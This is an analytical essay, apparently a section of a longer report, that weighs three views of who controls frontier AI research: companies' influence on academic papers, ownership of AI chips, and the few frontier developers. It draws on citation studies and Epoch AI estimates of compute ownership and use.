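An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers in the group have at least 570 citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. Those percentages match the h-index divided by the number of papers. This ratio favours small groups because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. Medians are a safer comparison, and the median company-funded paper has about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one.

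Knowing a paper's funder still says little about how often people will cite it. The correlation between funding type and citations is 0.133. Squaring that gives the share of variation that funding accounts for, about 2%. (Gnewuch and Ruas give 13.3%, which is the correlation itself.)

They also tested whether company-funded research is insular. They calculated the share of each group's citations that go to company-funded papers, then subtracted the average of the three groups' shares. Company-funded papers scored two percentage points, as they would if 14% of their citations went to one another and the average were 12%. Publicly funded and unfunded papers had higher scores for citing their own group. The comparison is rough because a small group has less room to build up a large score, but it gives little support to the idea that company-funded research is unusually closed.

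The evidence that company-funded work neglects older research is also weak. Works cited in company-funded papers were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for those cited in publicly funded papers and a little over five for those cited in unfunded papers, so the averages differ by about three months at most.

Some of the papers classed as "unfunded" probably come from inside companies, because a paper that Google employees write on salary may list no funder. The analysis also omits NeurIPS because the database Gnewuch and Ruas used does not cover it.

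### How often the two sectors write together

If companies steered universities mainly through co-authorship, joint papers should be common. Maganur and Kejriwal tested this on more than 125,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Teams have been growing, and larger teams are more likely to include researchers from both sectors by chance, so a raw count of joint papers would mislead. To correct for this, they built a Normalized Collaboration Index, which compares the actual number of joint papers with the number expected by chance.

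Let p_A be the probability that a randomly chosen author is an academic and p_I the probability that the author works for a company. If chance alone put teams together, a paper with *k* authors would include both sectors with probability

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p_A)ᵏ − (1 − p_I)ᵏ + (1 − p_A − p_I)ᵏ

The second term removes teams with no academics and the third removes teams with no company staff. The last term adds back teams with neither, which the formula has subtracted twice. The index for a month is the observed share of joint papers divided by the average of P(k) over all that month's papers:

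NCI = observed share ÷ expected share

An index of 1 means that the two sectors write together as often as chance predicts.

Maganur and Kejriwal's counts imply that about 72% of authors are academics and the other 28% work for companies, so the last term is zero. In a hypothetical month with ten papers, five have two authors and five have five. P is 1 − 0.28² − 0.72², or about 0.40, for the two-author papers and about 0.80 for the five-author papers. The share of joint papers expected by chance is the average, 0.60, or six papers. If only two are joint, the index is 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or 0.33.

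The real index was similar, staying between about 0.23 and 0.37 in nearly every month. It was higher, between 0.33 and 0.47, when Maganur and Kejriwal used hand-checked samples to estimate the sector of papers with unknown affiliations. The index showed no upward trend in machine learning or language processing, and a small one in research on how people use computers.

Their explanation is that only companies can afford the most expensive research, so only a few rich universities get to join in. Ahmed and Wahed's finding about the top 50 universities fits that. But a good part of the gap probably comes from the benchmark. The formula treats every author as a separate random draw from the whole field, while real authors mostly write with close colleagues. A paper with three authors from one laboratory and two from another involves two draws rather than five, which lowers the chance of a mix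 from 0.80 to 0.40. Collaboration between two universities in different cities would also score far below 1 by this formula.

The 28% may be too high as well. Maganur and Kejriwal assume that company staff make up half the authors on every joint paper. If the true proportion were a fifth, company staff would be about 18% of all authors, and with two random draws per paper, a little under 30% of papers would be joint by chance. The observed share is about 26% once the papers of unknown sector are assigned one. Two draws per paper is only a guess, but the calculation shows that the index can be low even if nothing keeps the sectors apart.

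By the same adjusted counts, about 36% of the 2025 preprints have company authors and 64% are purely academic. Any influence companies have over that 64% must come through money, jobs or tools.

*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) looked more closely at who writes the joint papers. Publishers' databases often miss conference papers or their authors' employers, so Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Software matched each employer to the Research Organization Registry, and people settled the cases on which three automatic classifiers disagreed.

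Researchers found 1,919 joint papers between companies and academic institutions, about 9% of the total. The share rose from around 2017, peaked around 2020 and then fell. Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, had the most joint papers, followed by Alibaba, which often worked with Zhejiang University. Eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese. So at these conferences, company influence through co-authorship comes from Beijing and Hangzhou at least as much as from Silicon Valley.

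### Whether companies narrow the range of topics

If large companies steer research beyond their own papers, this should affect which topics people study. Klinger and colleagues measured the variety of topics in about 90,000 AI preprints. Variety grew as deep learning spread, then levelled off and may have started to shrink. Companies studied a narrower range of topics than universities did and worked mainly on language, computer vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that often work with companies also had a comparatively narrow range, and smaller institutions may have helped keep the field varied.

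Färber and Tampakis found the same tilt in papers' keywords. Papers with a company author supplied about 7% of the keywords overall, more than twice that share in computer vision, and hardly any in the theoretical foundations of AI. Their share in AI ethics was close to the average. The difference is smaller in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 77% of the citations in company-funded papers went to ten popular fields, compared with 72% in unfunded papers.

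Yamauchi and Katsurai's result seems to be evidence against this view. They trained a language model to distinguish abstracts of papers written jointly with companies from abstracts of papers with no company involved. It was right 61% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time. They conclude that working with a company barely changes what a paper is about.

That conclusion depends on what the other papers were about. Joint papers would look like everyone else's if companies had no influence, but also if companies had influenced the whole field, because professors with no company co-author would be working on the same problems. The test can detect companies steering their partners only if it leaves out researchers who follow the same trends without a company partner. Klinger and colleagues' comparison over time suits the question better, although a new method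 that works very well would also draw people to the same topics, whoever invented it.

### From presence to steering

The numbers so far do not prove that companies steer research, because companies may back work that was already promising. A company that gives awards to the best-known professors in computer vision will end up with heavily cited papers even if the money changes nothing. Gnewuch and Ruas cannot rule this out, because they compare papers that got company money with papers that did not, and companies chose what to fund. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly won a company's grant with those who narrowly missed it.

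There is some evidence against pure selection. Färber and Tampakis cite Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), who found that AI scientists' citations jump at first when they move to a company. Talent alone cannot explain a jump in the same person's citations, though companies may hire people just as their careers take off. Selection can also steer research. If companies reward only some promising topics, students will notice, and the other topics will lose people without any company telling anyone what to do.

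Co-authorship is weak evidence of who steers joint research. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, the first author of about 80% of joint papers came from a university, so academics seem to have done most of the writing, and the two researchers call academia the leader of these collaborations. But the person who set the direction often comes last on the list. An intern's paper would count toward the 80% if the student gave only the university as an affiliation, even if a company manager had approved the topic and could have cancelled the project. In other cases the company's author may only have lent chips. These cases can look the same in an author list, so the 80% should not count for much on either side.

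Färber and Tampakis compared impact differently and found a considerably smaller advantage for companies. They sorted papers from 2012 onwards by whether the authors worked at universities, companies or both, and did the same for electrical engineering.

| Citations per paper | University | Company | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all journals and conferences: mean | 17 | 84 | 70 |
| AI, five leading conferences: mean | 24 | 80 | 38 |
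| AI, five leading conferences: median | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Electrical engineering: mean | 8 | 7 | 10 |

Companies look five times as influential as universities across all of AI when measured by mean citations per paper. But the median company paper at the leading conferences has the same number of citations as the median university paper, so a few famous papers produce most of the gap in the means. Without Google's papers, the companies' overall mean falls from 84 to 41, and without the top three companies it falls to 24. There is no clear gap between universities and companies in electrical engineering, so company research does not inherently attract more citations.

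The view that large companies steer research could still be right, because a few papers are enough to redirect a field. Google's 2018 BERT paper described a pre-trained language model that other researchers could adapt, and it had more than 15,000 citations in Färber and Tampakis's data. The typical Google paper could be quite ordinary and the company would still have set the starting point for thousands of academic projects. But this argument applies to Google and two or three other companies rather than to industry as a whole. Universities have also produced such papers, including a 2014 University of Toronto paper on a training method called dropout, which had almost 20,000 citations.

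Government and nonprofit funding is a harder problem for the view. At the conferences Gnewuch and Ruas studied, governments and nonprofits funded 51% of the papers and companies about 10%. If funding a paper means steering it, governments and nonprofits steer about five times as many papers as companies do. A defender of the view can answer that a company grant often comes with an internship, a job offer and a model to build on, while a government grant usually doesn't. That is plausible, but the case then depends more on jobs and tools than on the funding figures.

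Of the two, tools give companies more direct influence, since a professor can do without a former student but not without a model to start from. That influence depends on a lack of alternatives, so as long as several companies compete to give models away, none of them can block a line of research by withdrawing its own.

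## The view that the owners of AI chips are in control

Some analysts look at who owns AI chips to work out who controls frontier AI research. Each chip sits in one building and can't be copied, so the company that owns it can cut off a customer's access at any time. A company loses that control over a model it releases for free, because anyone can then copy the model.

The argument for this view starts from the scarcity of chips. Frontier research needs a great many of them, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A researcher with a promising training method therefore needs the consent of someone who owns the hardware. The technology analyst Carmi Levy, quoted in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), says that when the largest owners are "essentially the only game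 in town" they can influence prices, terms and availability. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue similarly in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power between countries.

This argument is more about the power to stop research than the power to choose it. Lists of papers and models leave out projects that were vetoed. Chip ownership data partly fills this gap by showing who could stop a project, but not whether anyone did.

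### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Companies do not publish inventories of their AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold and allocates the total among buyers. It estimates sales mostly by dividing each maker's AI revenue by average chip prices.

Until 2026, Google and Amazon kept all the AI chips they designed and rented out time on them, so Epoch AI assigns those chips to them. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips take the most work to assign, because Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and has many customers.

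Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. About 12% of Nvidia's revenue came from products such as gaming chips, which cloud companies do not buy. Microsoft's share of the data-centre revenue was therefore 19% ÷ 0.88, or between 21% and 22%. Epoch AI uses 21%.

The largest buyers also pay 5% to 10% less per chip, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the average price is (1 − *hd*) times the full price, while they pay (1 − *d*) times the full price. Each dollar buys them

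(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at 50%, that factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Out of every million top-of-the-range chips that Nvidia sold, Microsoft's 21% of revenue therefore bought it roughly 216,000 to 222,000 chips.

The analysts' figures date mostly from 2024, so Epoch AI adjusted them for 2025 to fit two kinds of public information. One is Nvidia's remarks to investors. For most of the year, Nvidia told them that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The first three accounted for only 37% in 2024, and Oracle is too small to account for the other 13%, so Epoch AI raised Amazon's and Google's shares to about 9% each.

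Epoch AI also used capital spending to estimate companies' shares of Nvidia's sales. If Meta had kept its 11% share, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, while the company was spending more on AI. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It gave Oracle 7% to 8%, because Oracle spent about half as much as Meta and put nearly all of it into equipment.

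Epoch AI uses a separate method to estimate how many chips CoreWeave has. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, and it discloses how much electrical power its data centres have. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI used that figure, and estimates for newer chips that use more power, to convert later additions of power into chips. As a check, it calculated that such a fleet would earn $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, while CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

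Epoch AI then runs its model many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the margin of error.

Most of the error probably comes from the 2025 adjustments. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, so about two thirds of the compute in the estimate was added in the year with the fewest analysts' figures. Epoch AI also treats Amazon and Google alike as Nvidia customers, though either may have cut its orders as it built more of its own chips.

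Timing adds further error, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until months later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, but estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation.

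"Owner" is a loose term here too. Epoch AI credits all of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, to the AI developer xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Lenders may also have a claim on chips that Epoch AI assigns to a technology company, because such companies can borrow against their data centres.

### What the estimates show

The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In an earlier version of these figures, the share rose from about 60% to about two thirds. The newer figures are three or four points higher, but the rise is similar in both.

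Google leads with about 5 million H100e. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sets out. The other four hyperscalers get most of their compute from Nvidia. Network World gives rounded figures for all five, which make it possible to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
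|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 million | 71.25% | 1,239 |

CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner, had about 852,000 H100e, or 4.3%. If no other owner outside the five had more, the remaining 29% adds at most about 120 points to the index, so the full index is between 1,240 and 1,360. The uncertainty in Google's TPU count matters about as much. The index for the five would be about 1,130 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 1,300 at the top.

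All these values are well below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Eight equal owners would produce an index of 1,250. The top-five share makes ownership look confined to a small group, but the index suggests that a developer refused by one owner has several others to try.

Google's lead also raises the index. Five equal owners with the same combined 71% share would score about 1,015, and Google accounts for half of the actual figure. But this calculation puts all the owners in the same market. Meta has no cloud business, so developers can't rent its chips. Excluding them raises the figure for the other four owners to about 1,410.

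The series stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI had not finalised its figures for the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expects the world's stock of compute to roughly triple again in 2026, so the series would miss about two thirds of the compute that exists at the end of this year.

The evidence since then is mixed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments of TPU compute in a single quarter. This would normally raise Google's share, but Google no longer gets every TPU. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself. Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of these chips in 2026, equal to roughly 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Nvidia's sales also grew fastest among customers outside the big five in the quarter to January 2026.

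### Governments, universities and countries

Epoch AI's ownership data leave out universities and include little on governments. The best source for both is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. Each used AI chips on a single campus and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

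Companies' share of the total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The combined share of governments and universities fell below 20%, although universities write more than two thirds of AI publications. The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, at the US government-funded Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips that had cost about $7 billion. The performance of the best company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the best public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates the ratio between them grows about eightfold in six years.

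The catalogue covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues relied on company announcements, voluntary rankings and similar public sources. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, publicises very little about its TPU machines, so companies' true share of capacity is probably above 80%.

The same catalogue puts 75% of the performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI has since tracked chips through customs records instead, which works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Bogaart and colleagues report the result, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

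| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Compute owned by the country's companies, end of 2025 | over 70% | just over 5% |
| Compute delivered to the country since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

China's share ranges from 5% to 15%, mostly because the rows measure different things. The ownership row excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Adding them to the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies bought officially gives 6.5% to 13% of the world total, a range that includes the 10% in the customs data. The 15% figure is older and comes from an incomplete catalogue, and China's share has been falling.

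Smuggling on this scale is plausible. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap could have other causes, such as goods that only passed through Malaysia, but it fits other reports of chips taking this route.

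Export controls have affected the quality of China's chips as well as the quantity. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the performance, 何 reports, partly because it depends on weaker chip models. These figures imply that the average chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere. After the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China, official Nvidia sales there paused. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper specifications. The United States has since licensed exports of the stronger H200, though Nvidia had not begun shipping it by January 2026.

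The controls cannot explain the whole decline in China's share, because American companies were also rapidly increasing their spending. Chinese companies also reportedly rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which the controls still allowed in early 2026, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. The American owners could cut off this access, so China is more dependent than its use of compute would suggest.

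GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) describes AI infrastructure as largely controlled by the United States and China. The two countries do rank first and second, but the United States is about seven times ahead of China in the customs data.

### Why data centres are the wrong thing to count

Some comparisons between countries count data centres instead of chips. Stanford HAI's index lists 5,427 in the United States. This method counts a small building full of web servers the same as Colossus.

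Almost all the AI compute that matters for the frontier is in a few giant sites. As of July 2026, just over 60 of these were running or under construction worldwide, three of them in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*). Together they have a capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, though this slightly overstates their share because some of that capacity is unfinished. A simple count of data centers would not show how much these sites differ from the thousands of ordinary ones.

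A data centre's existence also shows little about who controls it. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025. The data-centre company Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In Epoch AI's ownership data, this compute would be listed as Oracle's, and a count of data centres would add one to the American total.

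### Nvidia and TSMC

If owners have power because they can withhold chips, their suppliers should have even more. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e of compute in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5% of the total. Google's TPUs came second with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei each had between 130,000 and 230,000. The index for these five sellers is about 4,820, nearly four times the figure for owners.

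There is even less choice of supplier further up the chain. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design chips but depend mainly on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. A hyperscaler can avoid Nvidia by designing its own chip, but it still depends on TSMC. Microsoft's Maia 200, for example, uses a TSMC manufacturing process, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

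A supplier that refuses to sell chips to a company affects it slowly. Nvidia cannot take back chips it has sold, so it could not stop a training run already under way. But the world's stock of chips triples in a year, so if a company received no new ones for a year, its share would fall to a third of what it was, which would come close to excluding it from the frontier.

Nvidia uses its position as a supplier to influence who owns chips. It supports neoclouds, sometimes by investing in them, to keep a few hyperscalers from dominating the market. This support is part of the reason CoreWeave and its smaller rivals own as many chips as they do.

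Nvidia has less power to refuse a large customer. The five hyperscalers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and some have alternatives to its chips. Google trained Gemini 3, one of the leading models of late 2025, entirely on its own TPUs. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI saved about 30% on its compute fleet, before deploying any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch to them.

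TSMC would be harder to replace, but it is further from the research, since it makes chips to its customers' designs and has no say in which experiments run on them. The suppliers can therefore limit how much frontier research a company or country can do, but they have no practical way to stop a particular project. Their power looks most like control when a government directs it, as the United States has done by restricting chip exports to China.

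### Chips for rent and chips for advertising

The main objection to this view is that owning chips is different from using them for frontier research. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose users include outside customers. Google DeepMind, the company's frontier laboratory, shares the other half with services such as recommendation. Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook. Outside estimates suggest that this work used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025, although Meta has since moved towards frontier AI.

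Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A good part of the 71% held by the hyperscalers is used for advertising, ordinary business software and other people's projects, so that figure does not measure their share of frontier research.

A defender of this view can reply that the owner of rented chips can still raise the price or refuse to renew the contract. Prices did rise by about 30% per chip-hour in 2026, but Epoch AI attributes the increase mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have been buying so much compute that supply is tight. The owners collect the higher price but did not cause the increase alone, and it probably hurts small renters most.

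A refusal would hurt a large customer more than a small one. A university laboratory that needs a hundred chips can try dozens of neoclouds, but a developer that needs a hundred thousand in one place has perhaps half a dozen owners to choose from. With supply this tight, possibly none of them has that many free. Large developers protect themselves by renting from several owners. OpenAI got its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has since added Amazon and Google. If one of them refused, OpenAI would have to delay or shrink some projects, but it could continue most of its research.

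Owners also have a strong reason to rent out their chips. SpaceX now owns xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic, yet it has agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first Colossus data centre and part of its second for up to $15 billion a year. If even a competitor prefers the rent, owners probably seldom refuse large customers. Smaller customers bring in less money, and there is usually no public record when an owner turns one away.

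## The view that a few frontier developers are in control

On this view, control over frontier research lies with the few organisations that choose what to train and keep the resulting models, and it matters much less who owns the hardware. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does most of its work on chips rented from Amazon, Google and, since May 2026, SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with it. But Anthropic picks the experiments, cancels the ones that disappoint and decides who may use the finished models. OpenAI also rents chips and makes these decisions itself.

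The main advantage of this view is that it covers all three powers. Developers routinely choose, cancel and withhold research, whereas a chip owner's power is mostly the threat to withdraw the chips. But the view is right only if there are few developers and the owners of their chips can't overrule them in practice.

### How much compute each developer uses

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

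| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosures of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
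| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centres |

OpenAI has the highest central estimate, but the range for Google DeepMind is too wide to tell which of the two used more compute. The ranking depends heavily on the quality of the evidence, which differs between rows.

### From gigawatts to chips

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, but OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates compute from these figures. They could refer to the peak draw of the computing equipment alone or to that of the whole building, which is 1.1 to 1.7 times higher. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they cover only the computing equipment, partly because the whole-building reading would leave OpenAI with only a little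 over 1 million H100e.

An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and other computing equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. The GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore provides about 690 H100e with H100s and about 1,210 with GB200s.

OpenAI's mix of chips is not public. It rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched Nvidia's sales that year, after a delay for installation. At the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip. That group of 2.48 chips draws

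1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts

and provides 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, probably because it also includes older chips that do less work per watt.

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the power-based estimate of its computing capacity. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent about 1.64 million H100e at typical prices. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

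The Anthropic estimate is less reliable because it starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that provides only about 750 H100e per megawatt, and arrives at an average of 865. According to the memo, Anthropic had roughly three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a rush of new capacity late in the year could explain the difference. The total is at least plausible, since one Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e.

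Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned, of which about 69%, or 3.4 million, were probably running. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. The Meta estimate depends on a similar guess, that Meta's frontier laboratory got about half of the company's running chips. Epoch AI's range for that share is a third to four fifths.

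### The five developers' share of the world's compute

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. This total's share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100e sold by then were running. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go into service, and 12 million if they take two.

| Time from sale to service | Running worldwide | Five developers' share | Share with the same delay for Google's and Meta's chips |
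|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 31% | 36% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 38% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 51% | 47% |

The third column changes only the world total, which is inconsistent because a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. The last column applies the same delay to the world total and to the two companies' chips, which narrows the range to 36–47%. The central figure of 38% is therefore fairly robust to the delay, but not to the guesswork about DeepMind and Meta.

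Epoch AI leaves out most of the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could increase OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, which would raise the five developers' share from 38% to about 41%.

By this measure the five developers look much less dominant than the chip owners, since they used 38% of the world's compute and the five hyperscalers held 71%. The developers add only about 325 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of compute use, while the hyperscalers add about 1,240 to the index for ownership. A defender of the view would object that much of the other 62% goes to recommending videos, choosing advertisements, running open-weight models and training systems for biology or robotics, none of which competes with the frontier developers. The developers' share of the compute used for frontier research must be far higher than 38%, but nobody has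 measured it.

### Research and serving users

The five developers don't use all of their compute for research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The 2025 split would have given its researchers the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If all five had divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, about a fifth of the world's running AI compute would have gone to their research.

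Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced its models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. This supports the view that developers are in control, because they use the experiments to choose which ideas go into the final runs, and people outside the company seldom learn which ideas failed. Lists of released models show only the final runs. Developers also have a lot of choice over the final runs, since one with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

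### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI has not published later estimates for all five developers, but the available figures show rapid growth. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) puts the company's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027, up from 1.4 in 2025.

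SpaceX's two Memphis data centres had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents by mid-2026. After SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, about 1.1 million remained for its own laboratory, still more than the 0.62 million six months earlier.

Some people expect this growth to leave a few developers in control. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) sets out an argument from an interview with Dylan Patel. Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip than other buyers, so they can outbid them until the two companies use most of the available chips.

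The two companies had about 18% of the running compute at the end of 2025. To pass half by the end of 2028, their compute would have to grow about 40% faster each year than the world's. Epoch AI modeled a similar case in which the two start at 20% and grow 33% faster than the world each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. OpenAI's compute grew 33% faster than the world's in 2025, quadrupling while the world's stock tripled. For the 2028 forecast to come true, both companies would have to grow slightly faster than OpenAI's recent pace for three more years, and chip production may not keep up. This is possible, and if the two fell a little short they would still have over 40%.

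### Who makes the notable models

The other evidence for this view is the list of models that developers have finished. Stanford HAI took its counts for 2025 from Epoch AI's dataset in February 2026. Of the year's 95 notable models, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, one from academia and two from other organisations. American organisations made 50 and Chinese ones 30. South Korea was next with five.

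| Organisation | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 |
| Google (including DeepMind) | 12 |
| Alibaba | 11 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 5 |
| DeepSeek, LG AI Research, Tsinghua University | 4 each |
| ByteDance, Meta, Moonshot, University of Illinois, Z.ai | 3 each |

The five developers with the most compute made 46 of the 95 models, or 48%. The five organisations with the most models on the list, which include Alibaba instead of Meta, made 57%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole list is about 890, roughly half the level that American merger authorities call highly concentrated. Companies dominate the list, but by this usual standard no single company or handful of companies does.

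Tsinghua has four models in the table, although academia has only one. Both numbers can be right because Epoch AI credits a model to every organisation that helped create it but assigns it to only one sector. A model that Tsinghua researchers built with a company counts in full for Tsinghua, but under the 30% rule its sector may be collaboration or industry. At most one of Tsinghua's four models can be the academic one, and the same is true of the University of Illinois's three. The country totals also count a model in full for every country involved.

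The sector figures are therefore a form of affiliation data and share the problems of paper counts. Epoch AI defines sectors by the authors' employers but fills in the field automatically from the organisation's name, so a model that OpenAI releases without naming authors still counts as industry. This is sensible, but it means the 92% industry share is not independent evidence, because it partly repeats what the author lists and company names already showed.

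The tests for notable models favour companies more in recent years than in older ones. A model released in 2025 had almost no chance of reaching 5,000 citations by February 2026, so in practice it had to pass one of the other tests. The cost test also gets harder as models get more expensive. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million, the threshold would be $5 million, which few university groups could pay. Epoch AI keeps mainly the largest version of each model, but it includes other versions that are notable in their own right. A company that releases many models a year can be credited with many closely related ones, which may partly explain OpenAI's 19.

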